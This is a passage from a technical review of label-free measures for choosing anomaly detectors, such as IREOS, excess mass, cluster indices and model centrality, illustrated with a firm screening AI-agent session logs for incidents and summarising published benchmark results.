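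On 30 synthetic data sets, IREOS put the candidate rankings in exactly the right order. The outliers in those sets were the far tails of bell-shaped clusters, so the data satisfied the index's assumption by construction. The fast version chose the best of ten candidates on 10 of 27 real data sets. For many of these 27, Marques and colleagues had used the variant that was easiest for existing detectors. On one of them, Wilt, IREOS ranked the candidates in almost reverse order, with a rank correlation between −0.79 and −0.94 depending on the settings. Most of Wilt's labelled outliers lie deep inside the densest part of the data.

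IREOS can test a set of features in addition to testing a detector. A firm could do this once its reviewers have confirmed a few incidents. The evaluator gives the known outliers a weight of 1 and all other records a weight of 0. An adjusted value near 0 means that the features don't separate those outliers from the other records, so changing the features will probably help more than trying another detector.

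### Mass-volume and excess-mass curves

*How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?* (Goix, 2016) looks at how tightly a detector encloses the ordinary records. In the earlier example of files read and written, most sessions lie in a narrow band. Suppose one detector encloses 95% of the sessions in a band with an area of 600, and another needs the whole rectangle from 0 to 60 reads and 0 to 30 writes, with an area of 1,800, to enclose the same share. The first detector describes ordinary behaviour more precisely.

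The mass is the share of sessions inside the region, and the volume is the region's size (an area here, because there are two features). With higher scores for more unusual records, the mass-volume curve is

MV(α) = the smallest volume of a region {score ≤ c} that holds at least a share α of the sessions

Lower is better. Goix takes the area under this curve for α between 0.9 and 0.999. The excess-mass curve charges a price t for each unit of volume:

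EM(t) = the largest value, over all thresholds c, of [share of sessions with score ≤ c − t × volume of the region {score ≤ c}]

Higher values are better. At t = 0.0001, the value is 0.95 − 0.06 = 0.89 for the narrow band and 0.95 − 0.18 = 0.77 for the rectangle. Goix uses the curve only from t = 0 to where it falls to 0.9.

To estimate a volume, the evaluator scatters random points over the feature space and counts how many the detector scores as ordinary, so the detector must be able to score invented records. Both curves reach their best possible values when the detector's scores rise as the data gets sparser. The measure therefore relies on incidents occurring where ordinary sessions are rare.

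Ma and colleagues, who compared 297 detector configurations and found no label-free measure practically useful, describe the volume as the width of the range that ordinary records' scores occupy, rather than as a volume in feature space. This width is much easier to compute, since it takes one subtraction however many features there are, but it is a different measure. It depends on the scale of the scores as well as on how the detector ranks records, whereas the volume in feature space depends only on the ranking. For example, squaring scores that run from 0 to 0.4 shrinks the width to 0.16 without changing the ranking.

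The two versions can also give different results for a useless detector. If a detector gives a few random sessions a score of 1 and all others a score of 0, its ordinary scores span a range of width zero, which is a perfect result on the score axis. The same detector does badly in feature space, because it scores points everywhere as ordinary. An evaluator should check which version a software package computes. If the code of Ma and colleagues follows their description, their result for these curves applies to the score-axis version and is weak evidence about Goix's.

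Estimating volumes in feature space becomes impractical with many features, and Goix does it directly only for data sets with fewer than eight. For larger ones, he picks five features at random, trains the detector on those alone and computes the measure, then repeats this 50 times and averages the results. This evaluates the algorithm retrained on five features at a time, not the finished detector that the firm would run. The method can also leave out combinations of features. With 200 features, the chance that a particular pair, such as files read and emails sent, appears together in any of the 50 draws is about 2.5%. If the features are the 3,072 numbers of a text embedding, the 50 draws cover at most 250 of them, or 8%.

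Goix tested the curves with three detectors on 12 labelled data sets, giving 36 pairs to compare. In 33 pairs, AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve ranked the same detector higher. Excess mass also ranked that detector higher in 27 of those 33 pairs (82%), and mass-volume did so in 25 (76%). Guessing would match in about half. For these tests, Goix trained the detectors only on ordinary records. When he left anomalies in the training data, as a firm with an unlabelled log would have to, he reported 77% agreement.

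Goix concludes that "We (almost) do not need labels" for continuous data, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from three detectors and 12 data sets. The clearest failure was again on the Wilt data set, where excess mass ranked the three detectors in exactly the reverse of their AUROC order. Goix suggests that the anomalies there may form a cluster close to the ordinary records.

### Cluster-quality indices

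Researchers have long evaluated clusterings without labels by checking whether the members of each cluster are close together and the clusters are far apart. Nguyen and others adapted this method to anomaly detection in 2017, as Ma and colleagues describe. The evaluator splits a detector's scores into two clusters, the highest scores and the rest, and applies a cluster-quality index to them.

One such index is Xie-Beni. With n sessions,

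XB = [sum of (score − mean flagged score)² over flagged sessions + sum of (score − mean unflagged score)² over unflagged sessions] / [n × (mean flagged score − mean unflagged score)²]

Lower values are better. Suppose two of ten sessions contain incidents, and two detectors each flag the two sessions they score highest. The first detector picks its two sessions at random.

| | Random detector | Accurate detector |
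|---|---|---|
| Flagged scores | 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.7 (the incidents) |
| Unflagged scores | eight zeros | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Spread within the two groups | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 |
| Difference between the means | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Xie-Beni | 0 / (10 × 1²) = 0 | 0.12 / (10 × 0.55²) ≈ 0.04 |
| Incidents flagged, on average | 0.4 | 2 |

The random detector gets a perfect 0, and the detector that finds both incidents gets a worse result. Rounding the second detector's scores to 1 and 0 would also give it a perfect 0, without changing which sessions it flags. The index uses no information about the sessions, so it measures only how cleanly the scores divide into two groups. The evaluator must also choose where to split the scores. Ma and colleagues use the true number of outliers, which a firm without labels doesn't know. The firm would have to use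 the number of flags instead, which is 2,000 in the running example.

Li and colleagues use a similar measure, the contrast score margin, to choose a detector's settings. Their version compares the k highest scores with all the others:

margin = (mean of the top k − mean of the rest) / √(variance of the top k + variance of the rest)

A higher margin is better. The accurate detector above has a margin of 0.55 / 0.15 ≈ 3.7. The random detector's margin is infinite because the denominator is 0.

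Li and colleagues offer a proof that maximising the margin minimises both false positives and missed anomalies. But the proof concerns the scores of true anomalies and true ordinary records, and the evaluator has only the groups that the detector formed. A random detector would have a margin of about zero between the true groups, but the margin between its own groups can never be negative, because the flagged scores are by definition the highest. Li and colleagues warn against using the margin to choose between algorithms and recommend it only for comparing settings of the same one.

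### Three measures from Dai and Fan

Dai and Fan (2025), in *AutoUAD*, propose two measures that use only the scores and a third that also uses artificial records. The relative-top-median (RTM) assumes that a good detector gives most records low scores and a small minority much higher ones:

RTM = (mean of the top 5% of scores − median score) / (median score + ε)

A higher RTM is better, and ε is a tiny constant, such as 0.000001, that prevents division by zero. If the median is 1 and the top 5% average 4, RTM is 3. Subtracting 0.9 from every score doesn't change the ranking but raises RTM to 30. Isolation forest scores lie between 0 and 1, so a forest with a median of 0.5 can't have an RTM above 1, whereas RTM has no upper limit for the local outlier factor. A detector that gave 2,000 random sessions a score of 1 and the rest 0 would have a median of 0, and dividing by ε would raise its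 RTM into the thousands.

The expected-anomaly-gap (EAG) is for cases that RTM can miss, such as scores spread evenly from low to high. It splits the scores at a threshold and compares the distance between the two groups with the spread inside them:

gap = share below × share above × (difference between the means)² / (share below × variance below + share above × variance above + ε)

The evaluator computes this gap for every threshold within the top 20% of scores and averages the results, with a higher average being better. At each threshold, ignoring ε, the gap equals the product of the two shares divided by the Xie-Beni index. For the ten sessions above, split after the top two, the accurate detector gets 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.04, or about 4. The random detector gets 160,000, which would be infinite without ε. Like Xie-Beni, EAG can therefore rate a random detector above an accurate one.

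Dai and Fan call their third measure, the normalized pseudo discrepancy (NPD), semi-internal because it uses records that are not in the log. The evaluator sets aside part of the data and trains the detector on the rest. Then the evaluator generates as many artificial records as there are held-out ones, drawing each feature separately from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as in the training data. The artificial records keep each feature's typical range but lose the relations between features. In a log where writes are about half of reads, an artificial session might read 10 files and write 30. The detector scores both sets:

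NPD = (mean artificial score − mean held-out score)² / [2 × (variance of artificial scores + variance of held-out scores) + ε]

If the artificial sessions average 6 with a variance of 4, and the held-out sessions average 2 with a variance of 1, NPD is 16 / 10 = 1.6. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a nonzero constant, leaves NPD unchanged apart from the effect of ε. Random scores give about 0. Because the difference in means is squared, a detector that consistently gave the artificial sessions lower scores would get the same NPD as one that gave them higher scores by the same margin, so an evaluator should also look at the two means.

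NPD relies on real incidents resembling these artificial records, at least in breaking the usual relations between features. Dai and Fan prove an upper bound on NPD that grows with the difference between the scores of normal and anomalous records. The anomalous records in that proof come from the held-out and artificial data, so the proof does not cover incidents that resemble neither.

The measures were tested on 38 labelled data sets with four detectors: a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around most of the training records, an autoencoder, and two other neural networks, DeepSVDD and DPAD. For each detector, a search procedure tried many settings and kept those that gave the best value of the measure. A separate test used the measures to choose from a pool of up to 2,667 combinations of detector and settings. The table gives the average AUROC of the chosen detectors. "Random choice"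 is the average over a grid of settings, and "best possible" uses the labels to choose.

| Chosen by | One-class SVM | Autoencoder | DeepSVDD | DPAD | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.747 | 0.819 | 0.745 | 0.712 | 0.752 |
| Default settings | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.739 | 0.737 | 0.781 (isolation forest) |
| Excess mass / mass-volume | 0.714 | 0.831 | 0.744 | 0.726 | 0.758 |
| RTM | 0.765 | 0.822 | 0.736 | 0.740 | 0.794 |
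| EAG | 0.772 | 0.824 | 0.756 | 0.711 | 0.765 |
| NPD | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.744 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Best possible | 0.858 | 0.849 | 0.802 | 0.834 | 0.893 |

Judged by AUROC, neither RTM nor EAG differed significantly from random choice in any column. For the one-class SVM, both did worse than the default settings. NPD was significantly better than random choice except with DeepSVDD, where it made no difference. Dai and Fan add that the detector with the highest NPD was not always the best.

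The detectors in these tests trained on half of the normal records, so their training data held no anomalies. The firm can't clean its log like this because it doesn't know which sessions to remove. Leaving in 20 incidents among a million sessions would hardly matter, but leaving in 50,000 skipped identity checks would.

### What the measures would reward in agent logs

Suppose the firm tries a simple detector that ranks sessions by their number of steps. Its top flags are the yearly database migration and other very long but harmless jobs. These sessions also tend to have extreme running times and numbers of tool calls and errors, so they lie far from the rest on several features, and IREOS would give the detector a high score. Mass-volume and excess mass in feature space would probably give it a good score too, since cutting off the longest sessions removes a lot of volume and very few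 records.

Measures that use only a detector's scores can change when the scores are rescaled, even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose a detector scores each session by its length. If the median session has 20 steps and the longest 5% average 200, RTM is (200 − 20) / 20 = 9. If the detector reports the logarithm of the length instead, RTM falls below 0.8.

NPD would be close to 0 for this detector. The artificial sessions have the same average length as the real ones, so a score equal to the length doesn't separate them. NPD would be higher for a detector that picks up unusual combinations, such as few tool calls and a long running time, but an agent waiting for a slow server produces that combination without doing anything wrong. A bell curve can also generate impossible counts, such as 0.7 identity checks or −3 files read. A detector could get a high NPD by reacting to these values,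 which no real incident would have.

A detector that ranked the 50,000 skipped checks highest would be very useful to the firm, but IREOS would probably rate it poorly. The sessions resemble one another, and even at a clump size of 224, 50,000 high-scoring neighbours obstruct the classifier as much as 223 ordinary ones would. Mass-volume would also count against the detector, because leaving out this dense group would mean enclosing sparser regions to reach the required share. The Xie-Beni score would be perfect if the detector gave those sessions 1 and all others 0, and the evaluator split the scores at exactly 50,000. If the split were at 2,000, the other 48,000 would count as unflagged, and the scores in the unflagged group would be badly scattered.

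Rare incidents barely affect any of these measures. Suppose a log has a median score of 1 and an average score of 4 in the top 5%, which contains 50,000 sessions. A better detector raises the scores of all 20 incidents from 1 to 10, so they displace 20 sessions with a score of 2 from the top 5%, and recall rises from 0% to 100%. The average of the top 5% rises by only 20 × 8 / 50,000, so RTM goes from 3 to 3.003. If 2,000 sessions carry all the weight in IREOS, replacing 20 of them with the incidents can change it by at most 0.01.

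## Agreement between detectors and stability of rankings

Consensus measures rate a detector by how closely it agrees with others. They are based on the assumption that good detectors produce similar rankings because they respond to the same incidents, while bad detectors make different errors. Ma and colleagues adapted four of these measures to anomaly detection, and in their tests, selecting detectors with any of the four worked better than selecting them at random. However, detectors can also agree because they make the same mistake.

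### Model centrality

Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues designed model centrality for neural networks that generate images from separate properties such as shape and position (*InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, 2019). They expected good networks to be close to an ideal one, and therefore to each other. On images whose true properties they knew, the better networks did resemble one another, and the worse ones were far from the rest.

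For anomaly detectors, Ma and colleagues measure closeness by how similarly two detectors rank the same records. One of their measures is Spearman's rank correlation. With n sessions and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × sum of d² / [n × (n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a session's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. A detector's centrality is its average similarity to the other N − 1 detectors:

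centrality(i) = sum of similarity(i, j) over all other detectors j / (N − 1)

Suppose the firm has three detectors.

| | Correlation with A | with B | with C | Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.3 | (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.60 |
| B | 0.9 | – | 0.2 | (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25 |

The evaluator would choose A and reject C even if C were the only detector to flag any incidents. Suppose that A is an isolation forest and B a local outlier factor, both using counts of tool calls, that C scores the order of the calls, and that in all 20 incidents an agent deleted a folder before running the backup instead of after it. A and B rank these sessions as ordinary because counts don't capture order. C flags 16 of them and still has the lowest centrality. The correlation of 0.9 shows only that A and B score counts similarly.

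Centrality also depends on which detectors are in the pool. Suppose the firm adds two more versions of C with slightly different settings. The new versions correlate at 0.95 with C and with each other, and their correlations with A and B are as weak as C's. C's centrality rises to 0.60 and A's falls to 0.45, although neither detector has changed. Of the 297 configurations that Ma and colleagues compared, 81 were isolation forests and only seven used ABOD, a method based on angles between records. If the isolation forests ranked records alike, their number alone would have raised their centrality.

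A correlation over the whole log can also be high when two detectors flag entirely different sessions. If two rankings are identical except that the top 2,000 sessions in one have swapped places with the 2,000 that start at rank 500,001, the detectors have no flagged session in common, yet ρ is 0.994. Ma and colleagues also tried NDCG, a measure from web search that gives the top ranks more weight. The firm could simply count the sessions that appear in both top-2,000 lists.

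### HITS and ensemble pseudo-labels

HITS is an algorithm for ranking web pages. In Ma and colleagues' version, a detector earns trust by ranking suspicious sessions highly, and a session becomes more suspicious when trusted detectors rank it highly:

suspicion(session) = sum over detectors of trust × 1/rank

trust(detector) = sum over sessions of suspicion × 1/rank

The evaluator starts by trusting all detectors equally, then computes suspicion and trust in turn, rescales them and repeats until they stop changing. Suppose A and B both rank three sessions in the order P, Q, R, and C ranks them R, Q, P. In the first round, P's suspicion is 1 + 1 + 1/3 = 2.33 and R's is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 1.67. A and B then each get a trust score of 3.64, and C gets 3.19, or 88% as much. After more rounds, C's trust settles at 85% of theirs, and R's suspicion falls from 71% of P's to 67%. Repeating the calculation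 gives the majority's ranking more weight but adds no information about the sessions.

The weight 1/rank makes the top of the list count most. If every detector ranked a log identically, the first ten sessions would account for 94% of each detector's trust. An evaluator who plans to review 2,000 flags would therefore be judging the detectors mainly on the first few flags.

Ensemble pseudo-labels replace the missing labels with a combined ranking. The procedure comes from work on combining anomaly detectors, and in Ma and colleagues' version it runs as follows:

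1. Convert each detector's ranks to 1/rank and average them over all detectors. This average is the first target.
2. Find the detector whose ranking correlates best with the target and put it in the ensemble.
3. Make the ensemble's own average the new target, and consider the remaining detector that is closest to it.
4. Add that detector if the enlarged ensemble correlates with the target at least as well as earlier members did, on average, when they joined. Return to step 3, and stop when a detector fails this test or none remain.
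5. Rate every detector, including those left out, by its correlation with the final target.

The target is only as good as the detectors used to build it. In the example, A and B contribute nearly the same list to the first average, so C would probably come last again. *Less is More* (2015), which proposes selective ensembles of this type, notes that earlier ensembles were designed to have diverse members so that their errors would more likely be independent. A and B use the same features, so their errors are not independent.

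Both methods also produce a combined ranking of the sessions, which the firm could use directly instead of choosing one detector.

### UDR: consistency across seeds or settings

Unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR) compares versions of the same model. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, trained image models of one type under several settings, and repeated each setting with many random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices). Each run's score is its median similarity to other runs with the same settings:

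UDR(i) = median of similarity(i, j) over the compared runs j

UDR, the method of Duan and colleagues, gives a setting a high score if its runs agree. Duan and colleagues cited theoretical work showing why, for their type of model, good runs should converge on the same solution while bad runs differ. That assumption does not easily carry over to other types of model. When Lin and colleagues applied UDR to another type of image model, its scores were almost uncorrelated with scores based on the true properties.

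Ma and colleagues varied a detector's settings instead of its seed, and scored it higher if its rankings stayed similar. They doubted that good detectors give such stable rankings, because most are sensitive to their settings. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the local outlier factor's performance varied tenfold with the number of neighbours and an autoencoder's varied 37-fold with its settings.

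Suppose 100 nearly identical sessions contain the same forbidden export. A local outlier factor that uses 10, 20, 30 or 50 neighbours compares each of these sessions only with others in the group, so it scores them as normal. With 200 neighbours, about half of the comparison sessions come from outside the group, and the exports can stand out. If the four smaller settings produce similar rankings, UDR will select one of them over the only setting that can detect the exports. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that UDR can't detect a single good model in a pool, a limit they call the herd effect.

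### Refitting the detector

An evaluator can also check whether a single detector gives the same results when it is refitted. Many detectors are fitted using a random process. An isolation forest with 100 trees and 256 sessions per tree uses at most 25,600 of the firm's million sessions, and a new seed selects a different sample.

Azzari and Bicego (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of the Stability of Isolation Forest Results*, compared one isolation forest with 200 others that had different random trees, on each of 12 labelled data sets. On Cover, which has 286,048 records, 176 of the 200 differed significantly from the first in AUROC, and their values ranged from 0.796 to 0.949. On Breastw, which has 683 records, none did. Azzari and Bicego suggest that trees built from a small data set are more alike because their samples overlap more. Statistical tests also detect smaller differences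 in larger data sets, so the number of significant differences depends partly on the size of the data set. On Http, which has 567,497 records, 169 forests differed significantly although every AUROC lay between 0.997 and 1.000. Using more trees often reduced the instability but didn't always remove it.

The second check is to refit the detector on random parts of the log, which shows how much the flags depend on the particular sessions it was fitted to. Perini, Galvin and Vercruyssen, in *A Ranking Stability Measure for Quantifying the Robustness of Anomaly Detection Methods*, refit a detector on many random subsets and rank the same test records each time. They divide the ranks by the number of records, so that 1 is the most anomalous position, and compute

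stability(record) = 1 − (standard deviation of its ranks × weight) / Z

The weight is between 0 and 1, and is larger when the record's ranks cover a wide range or lie near the flagging threshold, because a change there matters more than one among ordinary records. Z is the standard deviation of random ranks, about 0.29 for a large data set. The detector's stability is the average over all records, so identical rankings score 1 and random ones about 0. The result settled after about 250 refits.

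On the firm's log, this average would hide most of the instability that matters. Suppose a session ranks 1,000th in half of the runs and 10,000th in the others, so the detector flags it only half the time. Its scaled ranks are 0.999 and 0.990, with a standard deviation of 0.0045, but its stability is still at least 0.98. The 2,000 flagged sessions are also only 0.2% of the sessions averaged.

A simpler measure for the firm is the overlap between two runs' flags:

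overlap = sessions in both top-2,000 lists / 2,000

The firm could fit the detector 20 times, each time with a new seed and a random 80% of the log, score the full million sessions with each fit, and average the overlap over all pairs of runs. Two random lists would share about four sessions, an overlap of 0.2%. The firm should also repeat the test while leaving out a whole week, customer or type of task, because a random 80% contains nearly the same mix of sessions every time. Stability fell when Perini and colleagues changed the mix of records between refits.

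If the average overlap is 60%, then in a typical pair of runs 800 of the 2,000 sessions flagged in one are not flagged in the other, so chance partly decides which sessions the reviewers read. This does not prove that the detector misses incidents, because all 20 incidents could be among the 1,200 sessions that both runs flag. The firm can reduce the effect of chance by averaging each session's rank over the 20 runs. It can also record how many runs flag each session, since a flag that appears in all 20 runs depends less on chance than one that appears in nine. Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis give a more formal measure of confidence for single records in *Quantifying the Confidence of Anomaly Detectors in Their Example-Wise Predictions*.

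High overlap is much weaker evidence. A detector that ranks sessions by their number of steps has an overlap of 100%, because its scores involve no random choices and don't depend on the other sessions. It will flag the same long, harmless jobs every time. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) makes the same distinction for rankings in general, where stability measures a ranking's robustness and not its correctness.

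Perini and colleagues compared stability with accuracy for seven detectors on nine labelled data sets. Stability had a correlation of about −0.05 with AUROC and about −0.4 with average precision, so the more stable detectors were no more accurate. The correlation with average precision may partly reflect differences between the data sets. When a data set contains more anomalies, average precision tends to be higher, and the stability measure penalises changes over a wider range of ranks.

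### Building a pool and using its disagreements

Agreement between detectors is more informative when they tend to make different errors. Using different features matters most, because two methods with the same features will both miss any difference those features don't record. Using different methods on the same features still helps. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* reports an earlier comparison in which isolation forests and nearest-neighbour distances worked best for records far from all others, while the local outlier factor worked best for records that were unusual only among their neighbours.

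The firm could build its pool in five steps:

1. Choose at least three sets of features that record different things, such as counts, the order of tool calls, and text embeddings of what the agent did.
2. Fit two different methods to each set, for example an isolation forest and a local outlier factor to the counts.
3. Refit each detector with new seeds and on parts of the log. If the overlap is low, average the ranks over several runs before comparing the detector with others.
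4. Count the sessions that each pair of detectors flags in common. Put detectors with very similar lists into one group, so that extra copies of a method don't get extra influence.
5. Give every group a share of the review time, including groups that agree with no other.

Stability also helps interpret a detector that disagrees with the rest. If C's low centrality came from random scores, its flags would change almost completely with a new seed. If C keeps flagging the same sessions, it is responding to something that A and B don't measure, though this could be a harmless habit of one customer or a fault in the log.

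Suppose A and B have 1,600 of their 2,000 flags in common, and C shares 100 of its flags with at least one of them. The three lists then contain 2,400 + 1,900 = 4,300 different sessions. The reviewers can read 5,000, so the firm doesn't have to choose between the detectors and can use the remaining 700 places for a random sample of the unflagged sessions. If a larger pool produced too many flags to read, the reviewers could start with the sessions on which the groups differ most, such as one that C ranks 50th and A ranks 600,000th.

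For each of these sessions, the reviewer should note which feature produced the high score and whether the session is an incident. One confirmed incident among the 1,900 sessions that only C flagged would show that A and B can miss incidents that C catches, which no centrality score could reveal. If a reviewer reads 100 of those sessions and all come from one customer's unusual but permitted workflow, the firm can give that customer its own comparison group and refit C.

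The confirmed incidents could also help the firm estimate how many incidents none of the detectors caught, but only under strong assumptions about how independent the detectors are. Those incidents won't appear in the list of disagreements. If the log doesn't record permissions, for example, every detector may rank a forbidden file access as ordinary.

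## Whether label-free measures pick good detectors

An internal validity measure uses only a log's features and the detectors' scores. Neither changes when a seemingly harmless session turns out to be an incident, which limits what any such measure can achieve. How much this limit matters depends on what incidents look like, and researchers can check that only on labelled data.

### One log, two worlds

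Because the firm's logs don't record permissions, its million sessions could look identical in two worlds with different incidents. The same detector would flag the same 2,000 sessions in both, including 20 bulk exports of customer records. In the odd-incident world, nobody had authorised the exports, so they are the month's 20 incidents and recall is 100%. In the routine-incident world, a manager had approved the exports by telephone, and the 20 incidents are short sessions in which an agent opened a customer's file without permission. These sessions look like thousands of others, the detector flags none of them, and recall is 0%.

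An internal validity measure has the form

measure = g(features, scores)

while recall also depends on which sessions are incidents. The features and scores are the same in both worlds, so the measure is too. An IREOS of 0.8 is compatible with catching every incident and with catching none.

The same problem affects comparisons between detectors. Suppose a second detector flags the 20 file openings but not the exports. A measure that rates the export detector higher will do so in both worlds, although that detector is better only in the odd-incident world. If every set of 20 sessions were equally likely to be the incidents, any detector that flags 2,000 sessions would have an expected recall of 0.2%, the same as flagging at random. A measure can help only if incidents are more likely in some parts of the log than in others and it gives higher scores to detectors that flag those parts. All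 the measures described so far rest on an assumption of this kind. IREOS, for example, relies on incidents being easy to separate from other sessions.

Learning theory has a related result about building detectors. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) studies whether one algorithm, trained only on data from familiar sources, can learn to recognise data from many unfamiliar ones. It proves that this cannot be guaranteed for all distributions, and gives conditions under which it is possible.

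None of this shows that the assumptions are false. If most incidents really are odd, measures that reward flagging odd sessions could work well.

### The largest comparison

In 2021, Ma and colleagues ran the largest test of these measures. They compared seven families of measures using 297 detector configurations, built from eight algorithms, and 39 labelled data sets. For each measure and data set, they selected the configuration with the best value, and used the labels only afterwards to calculate how accurate the selected detector was. *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, by Ma, Zhao and colleagues, is a later journal version with the same average-precision results.

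They compared the selections with two baselines. The first is a random pick, which has the average accuracy of all 297 configurations. The second is the average accuracy of the 81 isolation forests in the pool, which is what a firm could expect from an isolation forest with randomly chosen settings. The journal version's abstract mentions default settings, but the experiments used this average. The p-values in the table are for average precision, and a low value is evidence that the measure did better than the baseline.

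| Selected by | Mean average precision | Mean AUROC | p against random pick | p against isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0.342 | 0.704 | – | 1.000 |
| Isolation forest, random settings | 0.399 | 0.763 | – | – |
| Excess mass | 0.322 | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.979 |
| IREOS | 0.335 | 0.730 | 0.303 | 0.908 |
| Xie-Beni | 0.354 | 0.690 | 0.500 | 0.981 |
| Ensemble pseudo-labels | 0.371 | 0.749 | 0.002 | 0.730 |
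| UDR, best variant | 0.384 | 0.769 | 0.004 | 0.825 |
| HITS | 0.397 | 0.762 | below 0.001 | 0.494 |
| Model centrality, best variant | 0.404 | 0.771 | below 0.001 | 0.182 |

The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test. Some data sets are much harder than others, so the test uses the difference between the two methods' results on each data set. It ranks the 39 differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of those in the method's favour. The p-value is the chance of a total at least that high if each difference were equally likely to go either way. With three data sets and differences of +0.05, +0.02 and −0.01, the favourable ranks are 3 and 2, for a total of 5. Two of the eight possible patterns of signs give 5 or more, so p is 0.25. A p-value near 1 means that the method did worse than the baseline.

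IREOS has a lower mean than a random pick but a p-value below 0.5, because a few data sets with large losses can pull down the mean, while the test uses only the ranks of the losses. Xie-Beni has a slightly higher mean than a random pick, but its p-value is exactly 0.5, so the difference isn't evidence of an advantage.

None of the measures computed from a single detector's scores picked detectors with significantly higher average precision than a random pick. All the consensus measures did, but none picked detectors that were significantly better than the isolation forest. Ma and colleagues conclude that none of the measures would be useful in practice, because a firm would have to train a large pool of detectors to get about the same accuracy as one isolation forest, which takes little compute to train.

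Ma and colleagues tried ten cluster-quality indices for picking detectors. None beat a random pick, and two were significantly worse. Xie-Beni, one of the ten, failed even though they split the scores at the true number of outliers, which a firm wouldn't know.

IREOS was also very slow. It took more than 16 days on ALOI, the largest data set, which has 49,534 records, about a twentieth as many as the firm's log. Model centrality took less than an hour on the same data, and HITS and ensemble pseudo-labels took less than ten minutes.

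The negative result is less clear for some measures. By AUROC, IREOS beat a random pick (p = 0.006), and model centrality beat the isolation forest (p between 0.011 and 0.036, depending on the variant), though by less than 0.01. Average precision matters more to the firm than AUROC, because its reviewers read from the top of the ranking. Ma and colleagues may have tested Goix's version of excess mass, although they describe it differently. They link to his code and generated 100,000 random points, as he does to estimate volumes in feature space.

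The data sets also differ from agent logs. In 13 of the 39, outliers make up more than 10% of the records. The lowest proportion is 0.2% (20 of 9,868 records), in one version of PenDigits, and that is still 100 times the firm's base rate. On that data set, no algorithm's average precision, averaged over its settings, exceeded 0.040. The 39 data sets aren't all independent. Six names appear in both of the collections that Ma and colleagues used, and the two versions of Pima have the same numbers of records, features and outliers. Counting near-duplicates as separate data sets makes the p-values too small.

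The isolation forest was only about as good as the 84th best of the 297 configurations on each data set, and another algorithm had a higher average precision on 28 of the 39 data sets. COF, a relative of the local outlier factor, averaged 0.459 on Letter, where the forests averaged 0.089, but only 0.174 on Musk, where the forests averaged 0.990. Ma and colleagues needed labels to find that forests did best overall, so a firm that adopts an isolation forest as its default is assuming that its incidents resemble the outliers in those data sets.

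### Earlier and newer favourable results

Earlier tests made these measures look better because they were smaller or tested something easier. As Ma and colleagues point out, the original IREOS study compared 34 configurations of only two algorithms on 11 data sets. The study that introduced cluster-quality indices for this purpose took the true ranking, randomly swapped records near the top, and checked whether the indices got worse. It didn't use the indices to select detectors. Real detectors don't make errors by random swapping. A detector that consistently ranks long, harmless sessions at the top can still produce scores that split cleanly into two groups.

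Goix found that excess mass agreed with the labels in about 80% of comparisons between two detectors, but when it is wrong, it can select a much worse detector. Based on Goix's AUROC values, excess mass would have selected the best of his three detectors on nine of 12 data sets, with an average AUROC of 0.837. Always using the local outlier factor would have given 0.845. Most of the difference comes from the Wilt data set, where excess mass selected a detector with an AUROC of 0.325 although the local outlier factor reached 0.698. Without labels, a firm wouldn't have known to use the local outlier factor or that it was dealing with a case like Wilt.

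Some newer results are favourable, including Dai and Fan's for NPD, which used detectors trained on clean data. Another comes from medical imaging, where Rahman Siddiquee, Rafsani and colleagues (2026), in *AUCp*, select detectors using scans from people known to be healthy. They treat these scans as normal and every unlabelled scan as abnormal, then calculate AUROC from these stand-in labels. In their tests, selecting by this pseudo-AUROC gave better detectors than selecting by a common measure of how realistic a model's generated images are.

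The method depends heavily on how common abnormal cases are. If healthy people's scans get similar scores in both groups, and π is the share of abnormal scans in the unlabelled group, then

pseudo-AUROC = π × AUROC + (1 − π) × ½

In the Alzheimer's experiment, each unlabelled group contained 268 patients and 385 healthy people, so π was 41%. A perfect detector would get a pseudo-AUROC of 0.705 and a random one 0.5, a difference that is easy to measure. In the firm's log, π is 0.00002, and a perfect detector would get 0.50001. Even if the firm had a million sessions known to be harmless, chance variation in the pseudo-AUROC would be about 0.0004, which is 40 times the difference between a perfect detector and a random one.

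Rahman Siddiquee and colleagues claim to prove that the stand-in labels approach the true ones as the number of known healthy scans grows. More healthy scans reduce the noise, but they don't change π, so the pseudo-AUROC doesn't approach the real AUROC. It can still rank detectors correctly if π is large enough and healthy scans in the two groups are alike.

*Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026), which concerns detecting faulty machines by their sound, calls selecting detectors without labels "an open problem".

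### Published accuracy often depends on test labels

A firm that can't measure accuracy on its own log might choose the detector with the best published results. Those results can be too high, because researchers sometimes use the test labels to choose which version of a detector to report. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, measured this effect for detectors of unusual graphs, such as molecules represented with atoms as nodes and bonds as links.

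These detectors learn in many rounds, and the researcher saves copies, called checkpoints, at different stages of training. Lu and Yan compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint from the same training run: taking the one with the highest AUROC on the labelled test data, the last one, or the one that gave the lowest average anomaly score to normal graphs held out from training. Only the first way uses anomaly labels. Choosing that way gave an AUROC 0.051 higher on average than taking the last checkpoint (95% interval 0.040 to 0.062), across nine data sets and the 12 detectors of an established benchmark.

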